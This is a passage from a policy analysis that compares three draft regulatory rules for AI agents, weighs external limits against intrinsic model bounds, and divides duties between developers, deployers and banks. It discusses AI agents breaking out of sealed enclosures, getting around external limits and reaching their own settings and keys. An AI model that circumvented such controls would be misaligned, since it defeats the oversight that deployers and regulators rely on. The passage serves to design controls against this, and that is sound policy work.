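ControlAI's American brief is closest to Rule B, but it would add external limits. It would forbid AI systems from accessing outside networks "even with authorisation" if the regulator considered the degree or scope of access unsafe, so a firm's consent to the mail tool would not be enough to permit its use. A footnote explains that the application licence should stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use. This is an objection to Rule A, which would allow that. Rule C partly addresses the objection by requiring the developer to show an intrinsic bound for the most dangerous uses, but it would still allow a dangerous model to do harmless work under good external limits.

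Developers' own policies look more like Rule C. According to METR's *Common Elements* (2025), developers test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards if they find any, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards aren't good enough. A model with a dangerous capability can therefore be acceptable because of the safeguards around it. These policies are voluntary and can change. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer external limits, since a customer can't buy a capability that the developer has removed.

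Security engineers such as Anderson and Willison tend to trust the enclosure more than the program inside it, but both would probably reject Rule A as drafted. An assessor could verify a list of settings without establishing any of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Willison's test for dangerous combinations applies to the whole agent, as does the review in Rule C.

Of the three, Rule C gives the most defensible answers to the five cases.

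### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

Rule A puts nearly the whole burden on the deployer, but an accounting department that doesn't know what a sealed test enclosure is can't judge whether the model could break out of one. Rule B puts the burden on the developer, which has the expertise but would have to answer for every realistic use by every customer. Rule C requires each side to prove what it is able to find out.

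The developer would have to:

- test how well the model can get around common kinds of limit, and give deployers the results
- tell deployers before it replaces the model or adds a tool on its own servers, and keep the old version available while they test
- show the intrinsic bound before it publishes the weights or supports a use where one action could be catastrophic
- keep unpublished weights secure.

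The deployer would have to:

- specify what its system may do, and set limits that keep harm below the ceiling
- keep the settings and keys out of the agent's reach
- test the limits by trying to exceed them
- review the whole system before adding anything outside its change control plan
- tell the developer if the model tries to get past a limit.

The market access rule shows how to stop a developer and its customer from passing the duty back and forth. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a broker may hand over certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The broker can't hand over the credit and size limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system regardless of the contract. An AI law could similarly let a small firm hire its developer or a security company to configure and test the limits,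 while keeping the firm responsible for having them. The same clause should bar a developer from using its terms of service to transfer its own duties to customers.

The bank enforces the most important limit but supplies neither the model nor the agent, so it doesn't fit neatly into either list. Brokers have the equivalent position in the stock market, and the SEC gave them the main duty because they control access to the market. Giving banks the main duty would make them responsible for agents whose purposes they don't know. A lighter duty would be enough. Banks would have to enforce the limit the firm has chosen, refuse changes to it made with the agent's own credentials, and report the setting to the regulator when asked.

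Rule C requires an intrinsic bound before the weights leave the developer's control, but the developer may get no warning of a theft. The developer's security therefore has to be proportionate to the harm the model could do with every external limit removed, even if all its lawful deployments are as modest as the invoice agent.
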